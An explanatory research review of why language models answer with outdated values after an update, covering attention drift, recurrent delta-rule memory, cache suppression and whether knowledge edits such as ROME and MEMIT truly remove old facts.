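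A probe can read the current value while the model gives the wrong answer because the probe and the model's output step apply different weights to the same vector. Pushing the final hidden state along the probe's direction for the current value produced more correct answers than a random push of the same size, by 35.5 percentage points in Qwen and 70.5 in Llama. The same push in a middle layer had little effect on the errors. Because this method requires knowing the right answer in advance, it shows that the output can still change at the last layer, but not what went wrong earlier.

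Half of the conversations contain an ambiguous late message, such as "I am still thinking about visual when I compare options for my learning style." The benchmark counts this as a reminder, but a person could take it as a change of mind. These conversations produced 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers. When the researchers reworded the message to say that the choice was no longer current, the share of old-value answers in this half fell from 84.8% to 25.5%.

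The probe and attention measurements use the original wording. If Qwen interpreted the reminder as a new choice, it could represent the last formal update correctly and still answer with the older value, because that would be the user's latest choice. Some apparent failures to select the current value may instead be different interpretations of what the user meant.

A cleaner test suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers took a message that explicitly marked a value as outdated and moved it closer to the question, without changing any other text. Qwen then answered with the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position.

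### Where the attention goes

Guo and colleagues also measured how much of each head's attention at the answer position went to old values:

old share = attention to old values / (attention to old values + attention to the current value)

In Qwen, the share was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers, after adjusting for text length. The gap was largest in the late layers. In Llama, the gap was 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, although Llama often makes the same error. Qwen's gap may also partly reflect the reminders, since most of its errors come from conversations with a reminder.

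The researchers call this shift towards old values attention drift. They also compared conversations that contained a conflicting update with equally long ones that didn't. In all five models with reliable controls, the update shifted attention towards the old value even when the model answered correctly, so drift doesn't always cause an error.

To look for causes, they took 120 variable-assignment texts on which Qwen had failed. They made a successful counterpart of each by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments, so that the same values stood in the same places but no longer belonged to the variable in the question. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. The table gives the recovered fraction R of the margin between the current and old values:

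| Component copied from the successful run | Mean R |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Key vectors of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key vectors of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Key vectors of all assignments | 11.1% |
| Query vector at the end of the text | 11.2% |

As in the box-swap experiment, a high figure for late layers is partly to be expected. The result for the key vectors is more informative. Replacing the key vectors of the old assignments with ones copied from a text where those assignments belonged to other variables closed about half of the gap. Much of the error therefore came from the model matching the variable in the question to its outdated assignments.

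Copying the current assignment's key vectors from the successful text made the error worse. The variable had no earlier value in that text, so those keys may lack some sign that the current value replaced another. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads, few enough to test one by one. One head put 75% of its attention on the current value when the model answered correctly, but 40% when the model wrongly answered with an old value. In another head, that share fell from 57% to 8%. The information these heads would pass on from the current value hardly changed, so the difference was in where they attended.

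Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors set aside for testing. Removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, though some random sets reached almost 30%. Replacing selected inputs to the key vectors of a single head recovered 75% of the margin, compared with 6% for random inputs.

The researchers put the question at different points in the text. In 39 of 121 failed cases, Pythia already favoured the old value immediately after the update. In the other 82, it came to favour the old value only as it processed more text. Correcting the update's key vector fixed 93% of errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when it came after the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again. Over the same stretch, the probe's mean probability for the current value fell from 81% to 35%. The current value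 becomes much harder to read in this small model, so poor selection may not be the only cause of the errors.

### How old values compete together

Each old value can be a weaker match than the current one and still contribute to an error, because attention weights have to add up to one. Suppose a head gives the current value a score of c and the k old values scores of s₁ to sₖ. With a softmax temperature T, the current value's share of the attention among them is

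share = e^(c/T) / (e^(c/T) + e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₖ/T))

Guo and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer that copies each value with a probability equal to its share. If T is 1 and the current value scores one unit above every old one, dividing the top and bottom by the old values' common term gives

share = e / (e + k)

The current value's share falls from 73% with one old value to 48% with three and 25% with eight, even though the value and its score haven't changed. To keep a 73% share against eight old values, its lead over each of them would have to grow from 1 to 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1.

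This doesn't fully explain the errors, because the researchers mostly had the models choose the most likely answer every time. With eight old values, each has a share of only about 9%, so the current value would still win. For an old value to win, the scores must also vary from text to text, and having more old values then makes it more likely that one of them scores highest. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1, a standard choice, the current value scores highest in exactly e / (e + k) of the texts, where k is the number of old values.

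The formula can be checked roughly against Qwen's results on the variable-assignment texts, where nearly all errors were old values. If the scores stay the same, going from two old values to eight should divide the odds of a correct answer by four.

| Length of text | Accuracy with 2 old values | Predicted with 8 | Actual with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lines | 91% | 72% | 51% |
| 40 lines | 85% | 59% | 45% |
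| 80 lines | 70% | 37% | 38% |

The prediction is close for the longest texts and too optimistic for the others. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from about 100 texts, but the current value's lead may also shrink as updates accumulate.

One might expect the current value to have a secure lead because it is closer to the question. But many models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, and this doesn't guarantee that nearer values score higher. For assignments with otherwise identical keys, the score at a distance of d tokens is a sum of waves:

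score(d) = Σ w · cos(θd + ψ)

Each wave has its own strength w, frequency θ and starting angle ψ. With a single wave of strength 1 that repeats every 10 tokens and peaks at a distance of zero, a current value one token back beats an old value five tokens back by about 6 to 1. If five more tokens follow, the distances become 6 and 10, and the odds reverse. Real heads combine many waves and can learn to favour recent text at the distances that usually occur, so the example shows only that the encoding doesn't guarantee this preference.

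The one-layer model is much simpler than the networks it is meant to explain. It assumes that assignments differ only in position, so it cannot represent anything like the remove tag that Tang and colleagues found. It also has no later layers that could correct a wrong selection.

It also omits that old values reached the answer through later tokens in six of Ding's nine models. When Ding blocked the answer's attention to the correcting sentence, the old value influenced the answer more in all nine. So in those six models, the correction both supported the current value and helped carry the old one forward.

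### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes errors, moving that attention to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding a number β to selected heads' attention scores at the current value and subtracting it at the old ones. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2β). The fixed version uses the same β for every text, while the adaptive version uses the smallest β that reaches a preset ratio, up to a limit.

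A parser, a small program with hand-written rules, first finds the current and old values in the conversation. For comparison, the researchers also inserted the parser's answer as a plain reminder just before the question.

| Model | Accuracy without help | With redirection | With reminder | Old-value errors corrected by redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B (adaptive) | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
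| Llama 3.2 3B (adaptive) | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (adaptive) | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral 7B (adaptive) | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma 2 9B (adaptive) | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (fixed) | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (fixed) | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

After redirection, at least 98% of the initially correct answers were still correct. Applying redirection to random positions changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and reversing its direction lowered accuracy in every model. Redirection did better than the reminder in both Llama models and Gemma, but worse in Mistral and all three Qwen models.

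Neither method is a general remedy, because both rely on a parser that already extracts the answer from the fixed phrases in these conversations and could give it to the user directly. Redirection also requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples for choosing the heads. The results show that attention can change the answer in most of these models, but not that it caused the original errors. The conversations still contain the ambiguous reminders, so some of the corrections may override a reasonable reading of what the user said.

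### Two probes that seem to disagree

In Dokme and Heck's booking conversations, probes at the answer position could barely distinguish the current value from the other one. Probes in the preference conversations usually could, even when the model got the answer wrong. This is most likely because the two models had different tasks at that point in the text.

In the preference conversations, the model is about to write the value of a variable named in the question, while in the booking conversations it still has to choose one of eight possible slots listed in the instruction. Values became much easier to read when Dokme and Heck supplied the slot's name, but that follow-up didn't test whether the probe favors an old value or the current one.

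Other differences made the booking test harder. Its probes read an earlier layer than the preference probes, which read the last one. The preference probes were trained repeatedly on the same 21 values, whereas the booking test used pairs of values that were absent when the researchers selected the probe.

In the preference conversations, the last explicit update is always current, so a probe could also do well by detecting only the most recently set value. The same probe would score 50% on the booking test, where the closing message reinstates the earlier value in half of the cases.

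A last-layer probe trained on the booking conversations, at the point after the model has written the slot's name, could separate these explanations. If the probe could pick the valid value even when it was the earlier one, the missing slot name or the choice of layer would explain most of the disagreement. If it succeeded only when the later value was valid, the preference probes may have been detecting which value came last.

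## Can any model architecture erase an outdated value?

A transformer's cache keeps an entry for every token, so an old value can take attention from the current one. Recurrent models compress the text into a fixed-size memory and update it with each new token. In principle, such a model could replace "drawer" with "safe" and keep no record of the drawer.

### Adding and overwriting

Many recent recurrent models use linear attention, which removes the softmax from ordinary attention. The model can then combine all its key and value vectors into one matrix S, whose size doesn't grow with the text. In the simplest version, each token adds to the matrix:

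S′ = S + v kᵀ

The model reads this memory by multiplying S by a query vector q. Each entry v kᵀ contributes v times (k · q) to the result, so each value is scaled by how well its key matches the query.

Suppose that the two sentences about Anna's key produce the same key vector k, with a length of one, and the value vectors "old" for the drawer and "new" for the safe. Reading with k returns

old + new

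The memory contains both places but no record of which came later. Repetition makes this worse. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), the additive rule stores a repeated fact at double strength because it adds each value regardless of what the memory already holds. A text that mentions the drawer twice and the safe once would leave 2 old + new in the memory.

The delta rule makes this check. It reads what the memory currently returns for k and writes only the difference:

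S′ = S + b (v − S k) kᵀ

The write strength b lies between 0 and 1. If the memory held the old value exactly, reading with k now returns

(1 − b) old + b new

With b = 0.8, a fifth of the old value remains. With b = 1, it disappears, and the matrix is the same as if the text had never mentioned the drawer.

This depends on the two key vectors being identical, which is unlikely when the sentences have different wording. Suppose they have a cosine similarity of 0.9. With b = 1, the memory after both sentences is

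S = old k₁ᵀ + (new − 0.9 old) k₂ᵀ

Reading with k₂ returns exactly the new value, but reading with k₁ returns old + 0.9 (new − 0.9 old), which simplifies to 0.19 old + 0.9 new. A query at right angles to k₂ can return the old value alone, at up to 44% of its original strength. The second write cleared the memory only in the direction of k₂, so a linear probe could still find the old value.

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, simulated this with noisy 128-dimensional key vectors. The score was the result's cosine similarity to the new value minus its cosine similarity to the old one. Under the delta rule with b = 1, the score fell from 0.999 without noise to 0.738 when the two key vectors had a typical cosine of about 0.76, and to 0.128 at the highest noise level. Additive memory scored about zero throughout.

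*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) addresses a related limitation of earlier delta-rule models, in which one key vector determines both where the model erases and where it writes. The new design determines the two locations separately.

*Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) points out that Mamba, another family of recurrent models, has no such targeted correction. Mamba-2 multiplies its whole memory by a decay factor a and then adds the new entry, which gives a · old + new in the example. A decay factor of 0.2 would reduce the old value, the drawer, to a fifth of its strength, but it would do the same to every other fact in that memory. Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the delta rule.

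A trained model may also fail to use its architecture's ability to forget. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) found that Mamba-2 hadn't learned to forget reliably, and that beyond a certain text length, earlier tokens impaired its recall of recent ones too.

Hu also examined trained models whose memory updates resemble the delta rule. On *War and Peace*, their perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) rose by about 3% when Hu removed the part of the update that comes directly from the memory's current prediction, and more than fourfold when Hu froze the memory altogether. But a novel doesn't isolate changed facts, and Hu notes that measuring whether these models replace an outdated fact would require a test with an explicit change.

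### What stays readable in Mamba's memory

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared Mamba's recurrent state, which is its memory, with its residual stream. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a vector makes the model more likely to produce later. The estimate comes from the average effect that small changes have on the model's final layer, so the lens needs no labelled examples.

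In one prompt, Mamba-2 had to name the country north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but the lens detected it in both the model's recurrent state and its residual stream once the model had processed "Needle". In the recurrent state at layer 28 of 64, Seattle remained the lens's top word until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

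The state doesn't always retain such information. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never reached the state's top 100. It did become readable in the residual stream near the end, and the model answered correctly.

In a broader test, near the end of 80-word lists, the lens detected an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1's state, 6.7 in Mamba-2's and 5.9 in Mamba-3's. The average was 2.1 in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer similar in size to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. But this comparison leaves out Pythia's cache, where transformers store most of their record of earlier words.

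It is also unclear how much of this readable content affects the model's output. Removing up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's state, across the middle half of its layers, left all 37 initially correct answers correct. But pushing the state towards a different word often brought that word into the model's top five predictions, so changes to the state can affect the output.

None of these experiments tested outdated facts. Seattle is still the right city when the question ends, and later words on a list don't replace earlier ones. The results show that a recurrent state can keep earlier content that is absent from the residual stream, but they don't show whether an update removes that content.

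### Updated values in hybrid models

Many models combine both kinds of memory. *PACE* (Haller, Laitenberger and Akbik, 2026) describes the Qwen3.5 family as alternating layers that use the gated delta rule with layers of full attention. Qwen3.5-9B, one of these hybrids, appears in an agent experiment later on.

A model that combines recurrent and attention layers can erase an outdated value only from its recurrent layers. The recurrent layers also process text from left to right, so a later sentence can't change the hidden states at "drawer", and the attention layers still have their cached keys and values for that word.

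*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing updated values in hybrid models. At the second of the four difficulty levels in its StateBench tasks, a program repeatedly assigns new constants to its variables, and the model must pick the correct final state from five options.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. Models using Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate on this level up to 64,000 assignments, and hybrid models were nearly perfect. Transformers learned the task at the training lengths but got worse on longer sequences, either immediately or after about ten times the training length, depending on how they encoded position.

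General language models showed much less benefit. Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart, each with 7 billion parameters, reached only about 90% accuracy on reassigned values, even in each model's best text format. Their accuracy dropped noticeably on texts longer than those used for most of their training. A model whose architecture can overwrite values may therefore not learn to do so reliably from ordinary training.

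StateBench measures only models' answers. No published study appears to have looked for an outdated fact inside a hybrid model, or to have measured that fact's effect on the output after an update.

Such a test could use the texts in which the key and the coin start in opposite containers and both end up in the safe. Researchers would train a probe to identify the key's first container from the recurrent state after the move. If the update had erased the old binding, the probe should score about 50%. In a hybrid model, they would need to test the attention cache separately, because it would still contain the original sentence.

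### Clearing information at one position

A transformer can't change earlier positions, but within one position a later layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote.

Later layers can remove what an earlier layer wrote in gelu-4l, a small transformer with four layers. Across 300 passages, six attention heads in the third layer typically removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. Most of the removal stopped when researchers subtracted the first head's output from the information that the third layer's heads could pass on, so the later heads were responding to that output. But the output seems to represent a token's position in the text, so this isn't evidence that models clear outdated facts. The second layer also computes its keys and values before the removal, and these remain in the cache.

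*Deep Delta Learning* (2026) builds this kind of revision into the architecture. In a standard transformer, a layer has to compute the exact difference between what the residual stream contains and what it should contain. The new design reads the stream along a chosen direction, compares the result with a target and adds a correction. This applies the delta rule from layer to layer.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, divides the residual stream into two. Layers can write to a scratch stream and erase from it:

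scratch′ = scratch − e (k · scratch) k + w · new content

Here, e and w set how much the layer erases and writes. Layers can only add to the second stream, which the model uses to produce its answer. A model of this design with 290 million parameters predicted text about as well as a standard transformer.

Vemula built this architecture to test whether a separate answer stream would prevent massive activations, a few numbers in the hidden states that are far larger than the rest. These activations reappeared in the answer stream. The experiment didn't involve outdated facts. Erasing the outdated value "drawer" from the scratch stream at the answer position also wouldn't remove it from the cache at the position where the word was mentioned.

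### Suppressing and evicting cache entries

Other designs change how much later tokens can attend to old cache entries. In a standard attention layer, the token "safe" has no direct way to reduce the attention that later tokens give to "drawer". Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, added one by subtracting a penalty F from the attention score:

score = (query · key) / √d − F

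Each token can increase the penalty on earlier tokens, and the penalties accumulate. On inputs such as "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?", the model learned to use each assignment to mask earlier assignments to the same variable. It found a general solution to the task, while a standard transformer didn't. The redirection experiment in *When Context Changes* had a similar aim, but it needed an external parser to find the old values.

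Eviction deletes an entry that suppression would leave in memory, and *Random Attention* (2026) emphasises that this loss is permanent. Leviathan and colleagues evicted heavily masked tokens and added a training objective. Their model predicted 2,048-token texts as well as a standard transformer, with 47 times less memory for attention.

However, deleting the entries for "drawer" may not erase the old value. In six of Ding's nine models, later tokens carried that value to the answer, and their entries would still be in the cache.

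In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) proposes SleepGate, a system that targets superseded cache entries directly. It flags an entry when a later one seems to concern the same thing, and a small network then gives every entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. Low-scoring entries can be compressed or evicted, but the version Xie tested only suppresses them, by adding 5 · ln r to their attention scores. This multiplies an entry's weight before normalisation by r⁵, so an r of 0.01 reduces that weight by a factor of 10 billion.

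Xie trained a tiny transformer, with about 800,000 parameters before these additions, to report the latest of several values for one entity:

| Number of values | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepGate, latest value | 82.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 73.5% | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| SleepGate, old value | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 23.5% | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| Full cache, latest value | 8.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

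The comparison with the full cache is weak evidence that suppression helps, because the ordinary model had failed to learn basic retrieval. It got only 8% right even with a single value, when there was nothing outdated to suppress.

Xie suggests two reasons why SleepGate fails with 30 values. The more plausible one is that the system can't distinguish so many similar entries, so it fails to give the old ones low scores. The other is that the small amounts of attention left on 29 old entries add up. But if each old entry had r = 0.01 and otherwise matched the question as well as the current entry, their combined weight would be about 3 billionths of the current entry's.

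### When a question about the past follows

SleepGate's training rewards only the latest values, and Xie's test covers only those. But someone might ask where the key was before Anna moved it, or where Ben, who missed the move, will look for it. A system that suppressed the old value could still answer correctly if it lifted the suppression for such questions. After eviction, the model would have to rely on whatever later tokens had copied from the old value.

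Overwriting can also damage facts that haven't changed. *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three facts whose answers are "no", "yes" and "yes", where the first key vector is the sum of the other two. A linear memory's response to the first key vector must equal the sum of its responses to the other two, so if it correctly favours "yes" for both of those, it wrongly favours "yes" for the first. Additive memory gets two of the three answers wrong. Decay, the delta rule or a combination can reduce this to one error, but not to zero.

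Their solution adds a second memory X, a running average of the first:

X′ = λ S′ + (1 − λ) X

The model adjusts how much it reads from each memory, and with suitable settings it can answer all three questions. In language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the design performed better overall on text prediction and retrieval than other recurrent models.

The second memory also brings back outdated values. In the example of Anna's key, let b = 1 and λ = 1/8, with identical key vectors and no decay. After the update, S contains only the new value, the safe, but reading X returns 0.125 times the new value plus 0.109 times the old one.

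*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) instead adds a small cache of exact entries to a delta-rule model, because the model's fixed-size memory can't recover everything it has overwritten. The cache keeps the tokens that caused the largest writes. If the value vectors for the drawer and the safe are orthogonal and have length one, the first mention causes a write of size b, and the update causes a larger write of size b√(1 + b²). The cache could therefore keep both, and the model would again have to select between them.

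## Does editing a fact in the weights remove the old fact?

Models also store facts in their weights, and these facts go out of date when, for example, a company or country changes its leader. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact by altering a small part of the weights. After an edit, the old leader's name is in neither the prompt nor the cache. If it still appears in an answer, either the weights have retained it or the method used to look for it has introduced it.

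### A layer as a store of facts

Most of the evidence concerns locate-then-edit methods, which first find the layers that supply a fact and then change them. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it after an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They took 1,000 factual prompts, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in, and added noise to the tokens that name the subject. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring the one at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, and most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs.

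An MLP has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the hidden state into a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into the output W k. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which k is a key and W k is the value it retrieves. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. At the token "Needle" in "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark and the value helps the model answer "Seattle".

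To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

Here k* is the landmark's key, averaged over 50 short random lead-ins. The vector v* is a new value that an optimiser adjusts until the model answers "Paris" while its predictions after "Space Needle is a" stay about the same. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions the store's existing keys occupy and steers the change away from them.

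Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. If C is the identity matrix and k* has length one, the edit is the delta rule from recurrent models with a write strength of 1.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT handles many by spreading the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer as

Δ = (M − W K) Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of M are their target values. The last factor balances reaching the new targets against preserving existing facts. With a single new fact, the layer's output moves only a fraction q / (1 + q) of the way to its target, where q = kᵀ C⁻¹ k. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that it scales to 100 times as many edits as other approaches.

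### Why the old answer can survive

Like a write under the delta rule, an edit guarantees a new output for only one key. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what the same change does to any other key k:

W′ k = W k + p (v* − W k*), where p = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The other key gets p times the change, so it gets all of it if p is 1 and none if p is 0. Suppose an unusual context gives the Space Needle a somewhat different key, with p = 0.3, and the layer returned the same vector, "old", for both keys before the edit. For the different key, the layer now returns 0.7 old + 0.3 new.

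Editing a fact in one direction leaves the other direction unchanged, because a question that starts from the city uses a different key from one that starts from the landmark. Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the statement that starts with the Space Needle, so it needs its own edit.

The edit also leaves the other layers unchanged. Suppose five layers each add one unit to the score of "Seattle", and an edit makes one of them add six units to "Paris" instead. "Paris" then scores six and "Seattle" scores four, because the other four layers still contribute to "Seattle". The edit is optimised only to make "Paris" likely, which doesn't require removing those contributions.

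A layer's importance in recalling a fact does not show whether it is the right layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where causal tracing locates facts and where editing works.

Making edits reach further would risk disturbing other facts. An edit should have p near 1 for every key that leads to the old answer and p near 0 for every other key, but Hu and colleagues found that different facts had overlapping keys in all the models they examined. Repeated edits disturbed both original facts and earlier edits. The overlap was smaller in larger models, which should reduce side effects but may also mean that an edit reaches fewer of the other routes to the same fact.

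### The usual tests

Researchers usually score edits in three ways:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for editing.
- Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity, or locality, is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the old answer is still right and still more probable.

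For example, after an edit that changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model should also call him a physician when the prompt is worded differently, but it should still call Robert Millikan a physicist. ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalization and 75.4% on specificity in GPT-2 XL, which had a specificity of 78.1% before any edit.

These scores come from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. Its edits replace true statements with false ones, so that a model is unlikely to favour the new answer before the edit. Because the old value is the true one, anything that makes a model more accurate in general will also seem to bring old values back in the recovery experiments.

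All three scores only compare two probabilities, so an edit passes even if the new answer is at 50% and the old one is at 49%. With ROME, the new answer's average lead was much larger, but it fell from 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt to 62.7 on paraphrases. The tests also leave out reversed questions, misleading contexts and the model's hidden states.

### Deleted answers in the middle layers

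In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) were among the first to test whether such edits leave the old fact in the model. They used ROME to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, give a meaningless answer in place of a fact it knew. They then applied the model's output step to hidden states in earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and collected up to 20 candidate answers for each fact. The deleted answer was among these candidates for 38% of the facts. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the hidden states, recovered the deleted answer for 29%.

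One variant is closer to an update because it replaced the right answer with a specific wrong one. After the edit, the old answer was among the 20 candidates for over 99% of the facts in CounterFact, but for at most 45% of those in a second dataset, zsRE. These figures differ too much for either to be a good estimate of a general rate.

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't have learned the answers from examples. But 20 guesses could cover most of the likely answers for someone's native language, even if the model knew nothing about the person. Patil and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known, so it's unclear how much of the success rate is due to guessing. Testing facts that the model had never known would give a baseline.

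They also extended the editing objective to remove the answer from the middle layers. This reduced the rate of recovery from hidden states to 2.4%, down from 38%, but rephrasing the prompt still recovered the old answer for 28% of the facts.

### Contexts that bring the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one in certain contexts. They put one of three texts before the question: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how often Llama gave the old answer on their CounterFact cases:

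| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

All five methods had efficacy scores of about 95% or more. But the percentages in the table don't estimate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only cases in which a context had brought the old answer back. PMET and AlphaEdit weren't used to select cases, so the selection can't explain why their figures are higher than the others.

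A second difficulty is that each context names the old answer. A model that had lost every trace of Biden's presidency might still continue with "Joe Biden" after reading the name several times. Ding's control for corrected sentences could help. If the model produces some other politician's name just as often after a context that repeats it, the model is copying. The result would suggest that the old fact remains in the weights only if the model produced Biden's name more often than the other name.

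To trace what changes inside the model, Xie and colleagues also copied hidden states from the run with the misleading context into a run with the plain question. At the subject's last token, states copied into the earlier layers made the new answer less likely. The old answer still ranked below the new one, so the context seems to weaken the edit there without strengthening the old fact. At the last token of the prompt, states copied into the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one.

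In those later layers, a few attention heads wrote the old answer into the residual stream. In Llama edited with ROME, switching off those heads reduced the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer therefore remained more likely than the new one.

The researchers conclude that these heads, and certain directions in their output matrices, contain the original knowledge. But heads that copy a name from earlier in the prompt would produce much the same results, because they also write that name at the last token. The weaker edit at the subject is better evidence about editing itself, and the formula for p predicts it when a context changes the subject's key.

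### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to reverse edits by switching off weights. They trained a single mask, a list of which entries in an edited matrix to set to zero, on thousands of separate edits at once. The mask had to make each model prefer the old answer again while removing few weights and otherwise matching the original model. In most cases it removed 10% of the matrix or less. They then applied it to edits of other facts:

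| Model | Prefers the old answer, ROME | Original top prediction, ROME | Prefers the old answer, MEMIT | Original top prediction, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 77% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 72% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 66% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME mask also restored this preference for ten kinds of fact absent from its training data, in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

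The same mask is used for every fact, so it can't contain each fact's old answer. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old knowledge without erasing it. In their account, the edited layer produces an exaggerated signal, later attention layers respond to it too strongly, and the model no longer outputs the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer rose from 0.13 to 4.55, while later MLPs behaved much as before. Applying the mask removed most of the extra attention.

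ROME adds a matrix to W, so subtracting that matrix would restore the original model, including its old facts. The old answer may return simply because the mask disables the added matrix. A simpler method supports this explanation. Setting to zero the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most restored the preference for the old answer over 90% of the time. The mask is more selective, though, and doesn't just undo the largest changes, since the weights it removed had changed much less than average.

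Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and zeroing part of a layer might hamper editing no matter which weights were zeroed. Masking an equal number of random weights would show how much of the drop is specific to the weights they masked.

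### Finding an edit without the original model

Edits leave a recognisable trace. ROME edits a weight matrix by adding the product of one column vector and one row vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this structure can help identify the edited layer. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper also found edits to be concentrated in the strongest components of the edited matrix. Removing those components moves the model's output back towards what it was before the edit.

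Removing the strongest components entirely removes useful edits along with harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore weaken only the parts of these components that matter for chosen facts. They tested this on five models and four editing methods. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the model's top answers on the edits meant to be kept matched the edited model's 74% of the time, compared with 21% after removing the strongest components entirely. A baseline that edited the chosen facts again reached 85%.

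The training uses neither the original model nor the old answers. Its target is the output of the edited model with the strongest components removed. Because the method can't easily introduce an old answer from outside, any old answer that returns probably comes from what remains of the weights.

### Recovering old answers through the input

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the original answers from edited models by changing only the input. They trained a short prefix to do this on 1,000 edited facts, then placed the same prefix before questions about 1,000 other edited facts. When the prefix consisted of vectors that needn't correspond to any words, the model's top prediction matched the one from before the edit 80.07% of the time across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and five editing methods. A prefix of ordinary text tokens reached 49.0%.

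The prefix restored between 72% and 80% of GPT-2 XL's earlier predictions, but these predictions weren't always facts. Without any edit or prefix, the model gave the correct fact in only 21.7% of its continuations, as judged by another language model. Many of the restored predictions must therefore have been wrong answers or words that didn't state the fact.

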